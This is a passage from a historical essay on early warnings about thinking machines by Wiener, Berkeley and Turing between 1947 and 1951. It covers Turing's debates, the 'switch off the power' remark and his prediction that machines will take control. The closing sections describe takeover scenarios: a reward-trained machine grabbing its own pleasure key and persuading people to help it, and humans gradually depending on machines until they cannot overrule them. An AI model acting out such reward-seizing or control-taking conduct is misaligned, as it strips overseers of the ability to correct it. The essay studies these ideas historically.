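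Wiener compares a machine that learns to the genie rather than the monkey's paw, because it poses a different problem. It changes its own rules as it gains experience, so its designers know how it learns but not what it will learn. It will "in no way be obliged" to make the decisions that people would have made, or even ones they would accept. Suppose that a factory's controller learns by keeping whatever raises output. It might start running the line faster than the workers can safely manage, although nobody told it to endanger them.

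A machine that learns might take its instructions less literally, since it could in principle learn what people leave unsaid. But examining its rules beforehand would then be much less useful, because the rules would change. Wiener doesn't offer a way around this. He gives moral advice instead, saying that a man who leaves his responsibility to a machine, whether or not it can learn, will find the responsibility coming back to him.

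Wiener went further in his unpublished 1949 essay. In a passage reprinted by Vice, he writes that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He adds that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect it to be well disposed towards them. He ends the passage by writing that people can be humble and live well with the help of machines, or "we can be arrogant and die".

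This is the closest Wiener came in these years to predicting that machines would act against humanity on their own. It is hard to reconcile with "helpless by themselves", but he probably had different machines in mind. The governing machine of 1950 was crude, whereas the essay concerns a future in which people have chosen to make machines that learn. He says that defiance is possible, not that it is likely. He also doesn't describe how people would die, and "die" may be partly rhetoric in a newspaper article.

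He also doesn't explain how a machine would come to want its freedom. Butler hadn't explained it either, and Čapek thought nobody could. This makes the story of the paw more important. If a machine can do terrible harm while carrying out the purpose somebody gave it, someone warning about machines doesn't have to show that machines will ever have interests of their own. Wiener developed this part of the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he argued that machines may work too fast for people to step in, so people must be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

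### Berkeley's commission

Edmund Berkeley, an American actuary who had helped found the Association for Computing Machinery, thought a public authority could deal with the danger. His *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) was one of the first books about computers for general readers. It is mostly a cheerful guide to how the machines work, and Berkeley writes in the preface that they do the work of hundreds of people for the wages of a dozen. The last chapter is about how society might control them.

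Berkeley takes his examples of the danger from fiction. He quotes the scene in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) in which the creature confronts the scientist who made and abandoned him. The creature demands that Frankenstein do his duty towards him, and threatens to kill Frankenstein's remaining friends if he refuses. Berkeley also uses *R.U.R.*, in which the robots kill every human but one.

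Berkeley's remedies, however, are for a different kind of danger. He says that people will be free from "the threat of the robot machine" once they have an effective guarantee of physical safety and adequate employment. They can then welcome it as "our deliverer from the long hard chores of many centuries". Domin makes much the same promise in the first scene of *R.U.R.* But neither guarantee would have satisfied Frankenstein's creature, who wanted a companion, or Radius, who wanted no master. Berkeley seems to have used the stories to make his readers take the subject seriously, without expecting real machines to rebel, since safety and employment would hardly prevent a rebellion.

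To secure the two guarantees, he asks for the attitude "This is our business" and for a public body responsible for study, education, advice and "some measure of control". It might resemble an atomic energy commission, a bacterial defence commission, a mental health commission and a robot machine commission "all rolled into one". The first two comparisons suggest that by physical safety he chiefly means protection from automatic weapons, and therefore from the people who would use them.

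Berkeley's proposal is more practical than Wiener's call for a society with different values, because a legislature could set up a commission. But Berkeley leaves the commission's powers vague. The United States Atomic Energy Commission, which had begun work in 1947, could control atomic energy partly because the government owned the fissile material and nobody could make a bomb without it. Computers required no such material, only valves, relays and wire, which any large firm could buy. A robot commission would have had to inspect what firms did with ordinary parts, and the industrialists Wiener complained about would have objected to this as government interference.

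## Turing and his opponents on machines as rivals, 1947–1950

Alan Turing (1912–1954) expected mathematicians to resist the new machines, whereas Wiener expected industrialists to resist any control over them. In February 1947 Turing was at the National Physical Laboratory in London, designing a computer called the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and he described it in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Most of it is about memory, punched cards and binary addition, but near the end Turing guesses how the machine will affect the people who work with it.

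### Masters and servants

Turing expected the ACE to replace hand calculation first. In 1947 a "computer" usually meant a person who did sums for a living, and he thought the machine would do the work of about 10,000 of them. He divided the people who would run the ACE into its masters and its servants. The servants would feed in cards, mend broken parts and collect data, until mechanical limbs and sense organs took over these jobs. For example, a device that follows a curve could replace the "girls" who read values off it and punch them on cards. The masters, who would write the instruction tables, or programs, would probably lose their work too, because once a technique becomes routine, somebody can write a table that lets the machine do it alone.

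Turing suspected that the programmers, whom he called "masters", might not let machines take over their work. They might surround it with mystery and, whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion, offer excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He called such resistance to the machines "a very real danger". Nine months later Wiener wrote that skilled scientists might survive the devaluation of the human brain. Turing made no such exception for his own profession, though he expected the ACE to need a great many able mathematicians in the meantime.

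Someone who says that a machine can't do his job may be right, or he may be protecting his salary. Turing's argument provides a test, since a machine can follow any procedure that someone can write down exactly. But a programmer might admit that a machine could do his job and still object to handing it over, because someone ought to understand what the machine is doing. Turing gives this objection some support in the same lecture. He says that the machine interprets its instructions "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", and that trouble is bound to follow unless people say exactly what they mean. Wiener later used the story of the monkey's paw to make much the same point.

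Turing said that people had so far treated these machines as slaves, giving them only jobs that the user had thought out in detail and fully understood. He saw no need for this to continue. He imagined a machine whose instructions allowed it to change those instructions when there was good reason. After some time it might have altered them beyond recognition and still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps using a much more efficient method to get the results its makers first wanted. Turing compared it to a pupil who has learnt much from his master but has added much more by his own work. He thought that people would then have to call the machine intelligent.

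On this account, a machine shows intelligence when it makes progress that its makers did not foresee, so they cannot fully predict what an intelligent machine will do. Turing didn't present this as a drawback. He ended the lecture by asking for "fair play for the machines". He argued that people forgive mathematicians who blunder while trying out a new method, and that they should forgive machines too, because a machine that must never make a mistake cannot be intelligent.

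### The 1948 report

That autumn Turing went to Cambridge on a year's leave to work out how far a machine could do what the higher parts of the brain do. He finished his report, "Intelligent Machinery", in the summer of 1948. Copeland calls it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication, and Turing never published it. (Sir Charles was a grandson of the naturalist whose theory had given Butler his idea.)

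Turing discusses five objections to intelligent machines in the report. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's remarks about machines and society, highlights two of them. One is that people are unwilling to admit that mankind can have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing says that intellectuals are as unwilling as anyone, because they have more to lose. He says that even people who admit the possibility agree that it would be very disagreeable if it came true. He thinks it would be almost as disagreeable if another animal species superseded us, which he says is indisputably possible in theory.

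The other objection is a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to mankind.

Turing replies that both objections are "purely emotional" and do not really need refuting. If someone does want to refute them, he thinks argument is unlikely to succeed, though "the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect".

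A working machine would be a good answer to people who refuse to believe in intellectual rivals. It would not answer the charge of irreverence, which is that nobody ought to build the machine, because building it does not show that it was right to do so. Gonçalves draws the same distinction when he calls the objection about rivals ontological, meaning that it concerns what can exist, and the charge of irreverence ethical. Turing answers both by calling them emotional. He was entitled to reject the religious belief, but people get emotional about real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so calling an objection emotional does not settle whether somebody should build the machine.

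Gonçalves also finds the central idea of *Erewhon* in the objection about rivals, since Butler had treated machines as a kind of species that might evolve past human beings. The two ideas are somewhat similar, but Turing mentions a rival species only as a comparison. In this passage he doesn't describe machines evolving or people coming to depend on them, both of which were essential to Butler's argument.

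### Jefferson's oration and the exchange in *The Times*

In 1948 Turing moved to the University of Manchester as deputy director of its Computing Machine Laboratory, which had no director. His most prominent opponent, Geoffrey Jefferson, was the university's professor of neurosurgery. According to *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011), the Royal College of Surgeons awarded Jefferson its Lister Medal, and he marked the occasion with a lecture to the college on 9 June 1949. The *British Medical Journal* published it as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949).

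Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had done so. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused, or anger "when it cannot get what it wants".

Jefferson also thought the idea of machine-like thinking did harm. In a passage Gonçalves quotes, he says it suits some "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wears away religious beliefs on which good conduct has rested. Gonçalves connects this with the Cold War, so the dogmas were presumably communist. Jefferson may have feared that rulers who think of people as machines will treat them as machines.

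The harm Jefferson describes would come from people believing that machines can think, so it could happen even if nobody ever built one that could. It is also no evidence about whether machines can think, because a belief can be bad for public morals and still be true. His demand that a machine should feel what it writes is a better argument, but it hardly affects the question of rivalry, since a machine that designed aeroplanes without feeling anything would still put engineers out of work. The argument would matter more to the question of takeover if wanting something required feeling, because machines that could not feel would then never have aims of their own.

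*The Times* reported Jefferson's lecture on 10 June under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man", and a reporter then asked Turing for a reply, which appeared the next day. Turing said that what people had seen so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers, "and eventually compete on equal terms". He would not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The joke about sonnets contains an argument, since Jefferson was judging machines by human tastes that a machine might not share.

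On 14 June *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey. He called on "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves quickly from Turing's programme. He also wanted everyone who believed that human beings are free persons to ask how far the country's rulers shared, or might come to share, Turing's opinions. He wrote that even "our dialectical materialists", meaning Marxists, would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines".

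Trethowan, a monk who thought that only persons are free, probably did not expect hostile machines. His point seems to be that if a person is only a complicated machine, another complicated machine might hate people as a person can, so a consistent materialist ought to start breaking machines. This turned Butler's joke into an argument against materialism, two years before Turing cited *Erewhon* for his own purposes. Trethowan's own fear, like Jefferson's, was about rulers. But he raised a good question, because anyone who expects machines to compete with people on equal terms has to ask whether they will be friendly.

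The *British Medical Journal* printed the lecture two weeks after Turing's interview with *The Times*. An editorial in the same issue supposed that Turing had probably not meant his remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously". Max Newman, the mathematician who had invited Turing to Manchester, contributed a calming note. He wrote that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserves to be called thought, and if so how much, rather than whether they could imitate all kinds of thought, a distinction Turing had not made in his interview. Newman thought that work within mathematics was the most promising way to find out.

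### The Manchester discussion

Turing, Jefferson and Newman argued the matter face to face on 27 October 1949, in the university's Philosophy Seminar. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the zoologist J. Z. Young also took part. Copeland later edited rough notes of the discussion as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Much of the discussion was about brains. Young, for example, described how an octopus that had lost one group of brain cells forgot a simple trick in minutes instead of days.

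Polanyi argued that a person can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. His reply shows that rules may exist even if nobody can find them, but it doesn't show that the mind follows rules. Polanyi held that accepting somebody as a person means accepting that some of what they do has no specification.

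One question that evening was whether it is possible to "put a purpose into a machine". Turing thought it was, and described purpose as the use of previous combinations plus trial and error. Such a machine would try various actions, keep the ones that worked and return to them when a similar problem came up, and so behave as if it had an aim. This is a limited idea of purpose, and somebody still has to decide what counts as working. But Turing had at least begun to explain how a machine might come to want something, which Čapek had thought nobody could do.

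Jefferson was not persuaded. When Turing said that a machine could respond to a contradiction by retracing the steps that led to it, Jefferson asked whether human beings do this. Turing said that mathematicians do, and the notes record a murmur about whether mathematicians are human beings. Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious.

According to the notes, nobody took up Trethowan's question about hostile machines. The speakers were still arguing about whether a machine could have a mind, and those who thought it could not had no reason to consider what a machine with a mind might do.

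### The imitation game and the child machine

The philosophy journal *Mind* published Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in October 1950. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague, and replaced it with a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. He added that concealing these beliefs served no useful purpose.

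Turing answers Jefferson by imagining a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and is questioned about the line. The examiner suggests a spring day, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. He suggests a winter's day, and it says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When he points out that Christmas is a winter's day, it explains that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance". If Jefferson insisted that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, he would have to say the same about other people. Turing expects most of his opponents to give up the objection rather than accept this.

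Turing's argument works well against someone who is certain that machines cannot think, though it doesn't show that a machine feels anything. Turing admits that there is some mystery about consciousness, but he doesn't think anyone has to solve it to find out how well a machine can play the imitation game.

Turing calculated that about sixty programmers could write a suitable program in fifty years if they threw nothing away, and looked for a quicker method. He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try an altered one. This would be a kind of evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. A punishment signal would make the machine less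 likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. The teacher would also need another channel for giving orders, since a pupil who learned everything through rewards and punishments would learn very slowly. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method he thought "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing notes that reward and punishment signals do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. If he is right, a machine could learn to pursue whatever had earned it rewards without being able to feel disappointment, so Jefferson's argument that machines cannot feel does not show that they will never have aims.

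Turing also warns that the teacher will often have little idea of what is happening inside the machine, even if he can partly predict how it will behave. Even a small program could be hard to work out. Turing had put one on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a new number.

Wiener was alarmed that people would not know what a learning machine was going to learn. Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer the view that machines can do only what we know how to tell them to do. That view goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing pointed out that she did not write "only". People who repeated her remark usually meant that machines are unoriginal. But if a machine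 could do only what people know how to order, that would also be some reason to think it safe. Turing's reply removes that reason, though he does not say so.

### Heads in the sand

Turing answers nine objections in the paper, and the one he calls "heads in the sand" comes closest to a warning about machines. The objector fears that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful" and urges us to "hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing says that people seldom put it this openly, but that it affects most of us who think about the subject. He says we like to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like him to be necessarily superior, because then he could not lose "his commanding position". As in 1948, Turing expects intellectuals to feel this strongly, since they value the power of thinking more than others do. He doesn't think the argument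 substantial enough to need refuting. He writes that "consolation would be more appropriate" and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right to dismiss this objection as an argument that machines cannot think, because fearing a conclusion is no evidence that it is false. He was probably also right that the same fear lies behind some more respectable arguments, but he could not refute those by pointing out the motive. Jefferson may have had political reasons for wanting machines to be mindless and still have been right that they are. Turing seems to have understood this, because he answers Jefferson's argument separately and at length.

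But somebody who dreads thinking machines could also conclude, without fallacy, that people should not build them. A biologist who refuses to breed a deadly germ because he dreads the consequences is not hiding his head in the sand, since he believes that the germ is possible. Likewise, the Erewhonians smashed their machines because they believed the professor's forecast. People who are confident that machines cannot think have little reason to stop anyone from trying to make one that does.

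The argument against building thinking machines might still be wrong. Whoever makes it has to show that the consequences would be dreadful, that they are likely enough to outweigh the benefits, and that a decision not to build would hold when other people might go ahead. Wiener doubted that it would hold. These are questions about machines and people, so calling the person who raises them emotional does not settle them.

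In Turing's defence, he had set himself the question of whether machines can think, and the objector he imagines concludes only that they cannot. Whether anyone ought to make a thinking machine is a different question. But Turing also recommends building such machines. He asks what steps people should take now, proposes the child machine, and hopes near the end that machines "will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He therefore ought to have answered people who think them dangerous.

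Turing comes nearest to addressing the fear of what machines will do in his reply to the theological objection, which holds that machines cannot think because God gives souls only to human beings. He replies that people who try to build thinking machines would not be "irreverently usurping" God's power to create souls, any more than parents do when they have children. This answers the old charge of Promethean irreverence, but it does not help someone who has no religious objection and is simply afraid of the machines.

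Turing's offer of "consolation" is odd, because people need consolation for a loss they cannot prevent, and in 1950 nobody had built a thinking machine. He may have believed that somebody was bound to build one, but he doesn't argue for this in the paper.

The phrase "commanding position" also covers two different losses. People might stop being the cleverest creatures on earth, which would hurt their pride, or they might lose the power to decide what happens to them, as horses and dogs have. A chess champion who loses to a machine has lost only his title, and consolation may be all he needs. Consolation would do little for the people in *R.U.R.*, who lose control to the robots. Turing did not explain in 1950 how a machine that was merely cleverer than people would come to command them. He came closer to separating the two losses in his radio talks the following year.

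## Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing gave two talks in or around 1951 about machines that might outdo people. He ended the first, a BBC broadcast of 15 May 1951, by saying that people would feel humbled even if they could keep clever machines subservient by turning off the power. He ended the second, given to a discussion society in Manchester, by saying that people should expect the machines to take control. Writers often quote the two endings together, as Gonçalves does at the start of his study, but Turing reached them by different arguments.

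### Five talks on the Third Programme

The BBC nearly didn't ask Turing to speak, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Archibald Clow, a producer who met Turing in Manchester in 1950, advised against using him because he hesitated in his speech. Clow also suspected that a bad reception for the *Mind* article had made Turing too cautious to discuss it. A senior colleague, Christopher Holme, ignored the advice and wanted Turing to have room to develop his argument.

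His talk was the third of five that the BBC broadcast in May and June under the title "Automatic Calculating Machines". No recording survives, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) summarises all five from the BBC's transcripts. Each lasted about twenty minutes and went out on the Third Programme, a network for serious music, literature and talk. In 1949 a typical broadcast on the network had about 90,000 listeners, and the audience seems not to have grown by 1951. The network attracted only about one per cent of radio listeners, though academics and artists were overrepresented among them.

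Most of the speakers wanted to calm the newspaper talk of "electronic brains". Freddie Williams, an engineer at Manchester, talked about the difficulty of storing half a million noughts and ones. He compared one kind of computer memory to a man who shouts numbers at a distant cliff and repeats what he hears in the echo. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, said that one could count the electronic computers then in operation on one hand, and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge. EDSAC had 3,000 valves, and in its early days it usually ran for only a few minutes before something failed.

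The first three speakers disagreed about Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, quoted her as saying that the machine "can only do what we know how to order it to perform" and agreed, although Turing had pointed out the year before that she did not write "only".

Max Newman spoke three days later and was less sure. He said a computer obeys its instructions as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe or Macclesfield depending on how they are set. But he added that a fairly short program can produce operations so tangled that its own author cannot predict what it will do, so people should treat Lovelace's remark with some caution.

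Turing agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but denied that we must know the consequences of our orders. He said that a person who sows a seed gets a plant whether or not he understands germination. The example also suggests why this might be worrying, since a gardener can sow a weed by mistake.

### From calculating machine to brain

Turing's main subject was whether one can reasonably call a digital computer a brain. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he agrees that nobody was using computers in that way in 1951. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, like a military operation, and was happiest when there was least doubt about what would happen. Turing's claim was about how people could use computers, and he argued for it roughly as follows:

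1. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results, if somebody programs it to calculate what that machine would print.
2. The brains of animals and people are machines of this sort.
3. So a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

The first premise covers calculating machines but not bulldozers. A program that imitates a bulldozer moves no earth, but a program that imitates a chess player does produce chess moves, because a chess move is only information. If a brain's output is also information, imitating a brain is more like imitating the chess player.

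Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge the second premise. It requires that someone could in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation, and the astronomer Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes this impossible. The computer must also be fast enough and have enough storage to imitate a brain. Turing thought existing machines might well be fast enough, but that imitating a human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, unless engineers found better ways of storing information.

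Nobody knew how to write the program either. Turing compared the programmer to someone on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars, who can't get enough paper and wouldn't know what to write if he could.

Turing's argument therefore shows only that a suitable program exists if the brain is the right kind of machine, not that anyone will find it. He said that this was the wisest ground for objecting to the phrase "mechanical brains". He was inclined to believe that somebody would find the program, by a process closely related to teaching.

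Turing pointed out that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer. A new machine might therefore look much like the old ones. Butler's machines improved through visible changes of design, so the Erewhonians could recognise inventions and ban them. In Turing's account, the important change is in the instructions, and people who inspected only the machinery might miss it.

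### The switch, the pig and the rat

Near the end of the talk, Turing turns to what he calls the irrational arguments. He says many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they don't like it, and he sees several reasons why it is unpleasant. A thinking machine might turn out cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" He adds that even if people kept such machines under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel humbled as a species.

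In 1950 Turing had written that people fear losing their "commanding position", which could mean either their pride or their power. Here he separates the two. People who can still turn off the machines have kept their power and lost only their pride. But he says "even if we could", so he leaves open whether they can. He mentions the switch only to say that it would not make us feel better, not to recommend it as a safeguard.

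He then compares the machines with pigs and rats. Hardly anybody disputes that one of these animals might in theory supersede us, which would be "a similar danger and humiliation". But we have lived with them for so long, without them becoming much more intelligent, that we no longer worry about it, and we suppose that it will take several million years if it happens at all. Turing says the danger from machines is closer. If it comes, it will almost certainly be "within the next millennium", which he calls "remote but not astronomically remote", and it can certainly make us anxious.

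Turing says here only that if machines ever supersede us, they will almost certainly do so within a thousand years. He doesn't predict that they will, or that it will take that long. Earlier in the talk he said that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. He gives no reasons for choosing a thousand years. He may have expected centuries to pass between that machine and one that superseded us, or he may have picked a figure that nobody could call rash.

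Turing's comparison with pigs suggests a good argument that he does not spell out. Farmers breed pigs for meat and have never wanted cleverer ones, whereas Turing and his colleagues were deliberately trying to make machines more intelligent. In Butler's theory, buyers select machines for usefulness, which gives no reason to expect an engine to become a rival. But people want a thinking machine for its intelligence, so selecting for usefulness would make it more of a rival, at least in intelligence. The argument does not settle whether the machine would also acquire aims of its own.

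People who spoke on this subject usually ended with what Turing called "a grain of comfort", naming something no machine could ever do, such as write good English or smoke a pipe. Turing said he could offer no such comfort, because he believed that nobody could set such limits. But he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because he thought the results would have something of the unpleasantness of artificial flowers.

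Martin Armstrong reviewed the talk on 24 May in *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine. Jones could find no other review of any of the five talks. Armstrong wrote that every few minutes he had wanted to put up his "schoolboy hand" and ask Turing what he meant. He admitted that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it seemed to him to misuse words, not because it frightened him. He argued that anyone who says a machine thinks is defining thought as a mechanical process.

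This is a fair objection to Turing's second premise, which assumes that the brain is a kind of machine, but it has no bearing on the danger. A person can lose a chess game to a machine whether or not the machine thinks, and people could lose their position to machines in the same way.

Christopher Strachey, a teacher at Harrow School and later a prominent theorist of programming, liked the talk better. Right after it, he wrote Turing a four-page letter, mostly about the idea that making a computer think would resemble teaching. He called the talk stimulating and suspected that many people would find it provocative. Turing's mother listened at Turing's house. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her biography of him, she recalls that he refused to join her but "plucked up courage" to hear the repeat on 3 July.

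### The lecture to the '51 Society

The second talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, is harder to date. The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the typescripts at King's College, Cambridge, describes it as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester and dates it only "c. 1951".

The '51 Society was a radio programme as well as a club. According to Copeland's introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing gave the talk on the programme, which the BBC's Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. A guest spoke first, and a panel then discussed the talk. Its regular members included Newman, Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. *The Fifty-One Society* (Coles and Smith, 2006), a history based on the BBC's files, dates the first broadcast to 1 November 1951. The producer recorded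 each discussion and edited it before it went out.

If Turing spoke after the programme had begun, this talk came at least five months after the one about the pig and the rat, and possibly in 1952. But he might have spoken at a session that the BBC recorded before November. The talk may never have been broadcast. Gonçalves and Copeland both count it as a broadcast, but Jones writes that the speakers in the May series made no further BBC broadcasts about computers except for one discussion in January 1952. Turing's mother also mentions no broadcast between the May talk and that discussion. Jones may have missed a programme that the BBC did not list as being about computers. The dates are too uncertain to show that Turing changed his mind between the two talks.

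Turing's mother printed the text in her 1959 biography of him. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996, and Copeland later included it in *The Essential Turing*. The two later versions differ slightly near the end, where Turing tells intellectuals that they need not fear for their jobs. In Copeland's version, which Gonçalves quotes, they will have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and so keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The journal's version leaves out the quoted phrase.

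### A machine with a schoolmaster

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questions the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He first concedes to his opponents that, as he reads a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, any machine built to give only correct answers will sometimes fail to answer a question that a mathematician could settle. As in his 1947 lecture, he therefore wants a machine that may make mistakes and can learn from them.

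Turing describes how such a machine might work in more detail than he had described the child machine of 1950. People type remarks to it and it types its replies. It has no hands or feet, so it spends most of its time on games such as chess and Go. Its memory is a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it has said and every move it has made. It also has what Turing calls "indexes of experiences", which help it find things in that list. One index might list every word it has met and when it came up, and another might list the patterns of stones that have occurred on parts of a Go board.

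When the machine has to choose an action, it looks up features of its present situation in the indexes and finds what it did in similar situations and how well that turned out. Suppose a pattern of stones on the Go board has come up five times before. The machine attacked three times, with two good results and one bad, and defended twice, both times with bad results. This index favours attacking. Another index, which records how crowded the board was, may favour defending. Turing suggests that at first the machine could do whatever has the most votes in its favour. Much later in its education, it might study its own record and work out a better rule.

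The machine learns from rewards and punishments, like the child machine of 1950. Its schoolmaster gives these by pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain. After a while the machine will treat things that have often gone with pleasure as desirable, and avoid things that have often gone with pain. If the schoolmaster has usually made angry remarks just before pressing the pain key, he can stop using the key and rely on the remarks alone.

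Turing worries that an experimenter could cheat by choosing lessons that merely build up a design he already had in mind. To prevent this, he suggests that a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings should teach it. The mechanic who built the machine may repair it and, if he suspects a fault, return it to an earlier state and have the schoolmaster repeat the lessons from there, but he may not teach. Turing says that nobody would follow these rules during the experiments themselves, since they serve only to show that the mechanic is honest.

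Turing had already suggested that trial and error could give a machine a purpose. This machine would also come to pursue things that nobody had rewarded directly, and the schoolmaster might not know what they were.

### Ten forced choices

Turing adds a random element to the machine, a tape with a random sequence of noughts and ones, in equal numbers, which the machine uses to make choices. Two machines taught the same lessons by the same schoolmaster could then develop differently. In his May talk he had suggested something similar, a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, to make a machine appear to have free will. Here the purpose is more practical, because an experimenter can fake some of the entries on the tape to steer the machine's development.

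He imagines forcing the machine's choice at ten particular points. Suppose that each is a choice between two options and that an honest tape would pick either with equal probability. The chance that an unforced machine makes all ten choices in the same way is then

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

So about one unforced machine in 1,024 would make the same ten choices by luck and, other things being equal, develop as far as the forced one. An experimenter who prefers not to interfere could build 1,024 machines and look for the best, with about a 63 per cent chance that at least one had made all ten choices. Each further forced choice doubles the number of machines needed for the same chance, so matching twenty would take more than a million.

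Turing says nobody can make the claim exact, because "degree of development" is a matter of opinion. He also notes that the forced machine may have been lucky in its other choices, in which case fewer than one unforced machine in 1,024 would match it. But if four of the 1,024 possible sequences led to equally good results, one unforced machine in 256 would do as well.

The example shows that an experimenter who knows which ten choices matter, and which way to force them, can achieve a lot with a little steering. Forcing choices is also a third way for people to control the machine, along with the two keys and the mechanic's power to return it to an earlier state. Turing mentions none of these controls when he discusses what the machines will do.

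### How the machines take control

In the last paragraph of the talk Turing assumes "for the sake of argument" that people really can build such machines, and considers what would happen if they did. He expects great opposition, from religious people unless they have become more tolerant since Galileo's time, and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Then, in three sentences, he gets from machines that learn to machines that rule. One can set out his reasoning like this:

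1. People can build machines that learn from experience.
2. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".
3. The machines will not die.
4. They will be able to talk to each other and so sharpen their wits.
5. At some stage, therefore, we should expect them to take control, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

Turing seems to intend the third and fourth premises as support for the second. A mathematician spends twenty years or more learning his subject, works for forty and dies, and his successor has to start again from arithmetic. A machine could keep building on what it had already learned. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because humanity keeps what it has learned in books, and people also sharpen their wits by talking. Turing could have strengthened the premise by adding that an operator can copy the contents of one computer's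 store into another, so a thousand machines could use what one had learned.

The fourth premise works best for subjects like chess, where two machines can play each other repeatedly and the result of each game shows which did better. On other subjects a schoolmaster has to press the keys, or the machines may only confirm each other's mistakes. They would then improve no faster than he can judge their work. But some pupils surpass their teachers, so this would slow the machines down without necessarily keeping them below human level.

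Even if machines become much more intelligent than people, they won't necessarily take control. Governments employ scientists who are cleverer than ministers, and the scientists do not usually seize power. To take control, the machines would need a reason to do it, or people who wanted them to have it. They would also need some means, such as money, weapons or people willing to follow their instructions, and Turing's machine has only a typewriter.

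Turing doesn't say why or how machines would take control, though his design suggests a possible motive. A machine that has learned to pursue whatever goes with the pleasure key might do best by getting hold of the key, and it could use its typewriter to persuade somebody to help. Turing doesn't discuss this possibility, and a machine that did this would be closer to Čapek's Radius than to anything in Butler.

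Turing does not explain how machines would take control but refers to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which does. Butler's machines need no motive and use no force, because people gradually come to depend on the conveniences they provide. With thinking machines, a firm might ask a machine which products to make because its answers are better than the manager's, and firms that don't ask might go bankrupt. Governments might do the same with taxes, and doctors with treatments. After a generation or two, nobody would be able to do these jobs unaided or check the machine's answers, so people would do what it advised. Turing's argument therefore needs two further premises: that people will hand over decisions to whatever decides better, and that they will eventually be unable to take them back.

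Both are plausible but not certain. People often prefer to make their own decisions, even if they make them badly, and some would insist on keeping the skills they needed to check the machines. The extra line in Copeland's version fits the idea of dependence rather well, because intellectuals who spend their days trying to understand what the machines are saying are no longer in a good position to overrule them. The journal's version lacks that line, so it supports this reading less.

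Turing's schoolmaster does not appear to work for anyone in particular. If he worked for a company that owned the machines and decided which answers earned pleasure, the company might be the one in control, and everyone else would be a victim of the company's misuse of the machines, not of the machines themselves.

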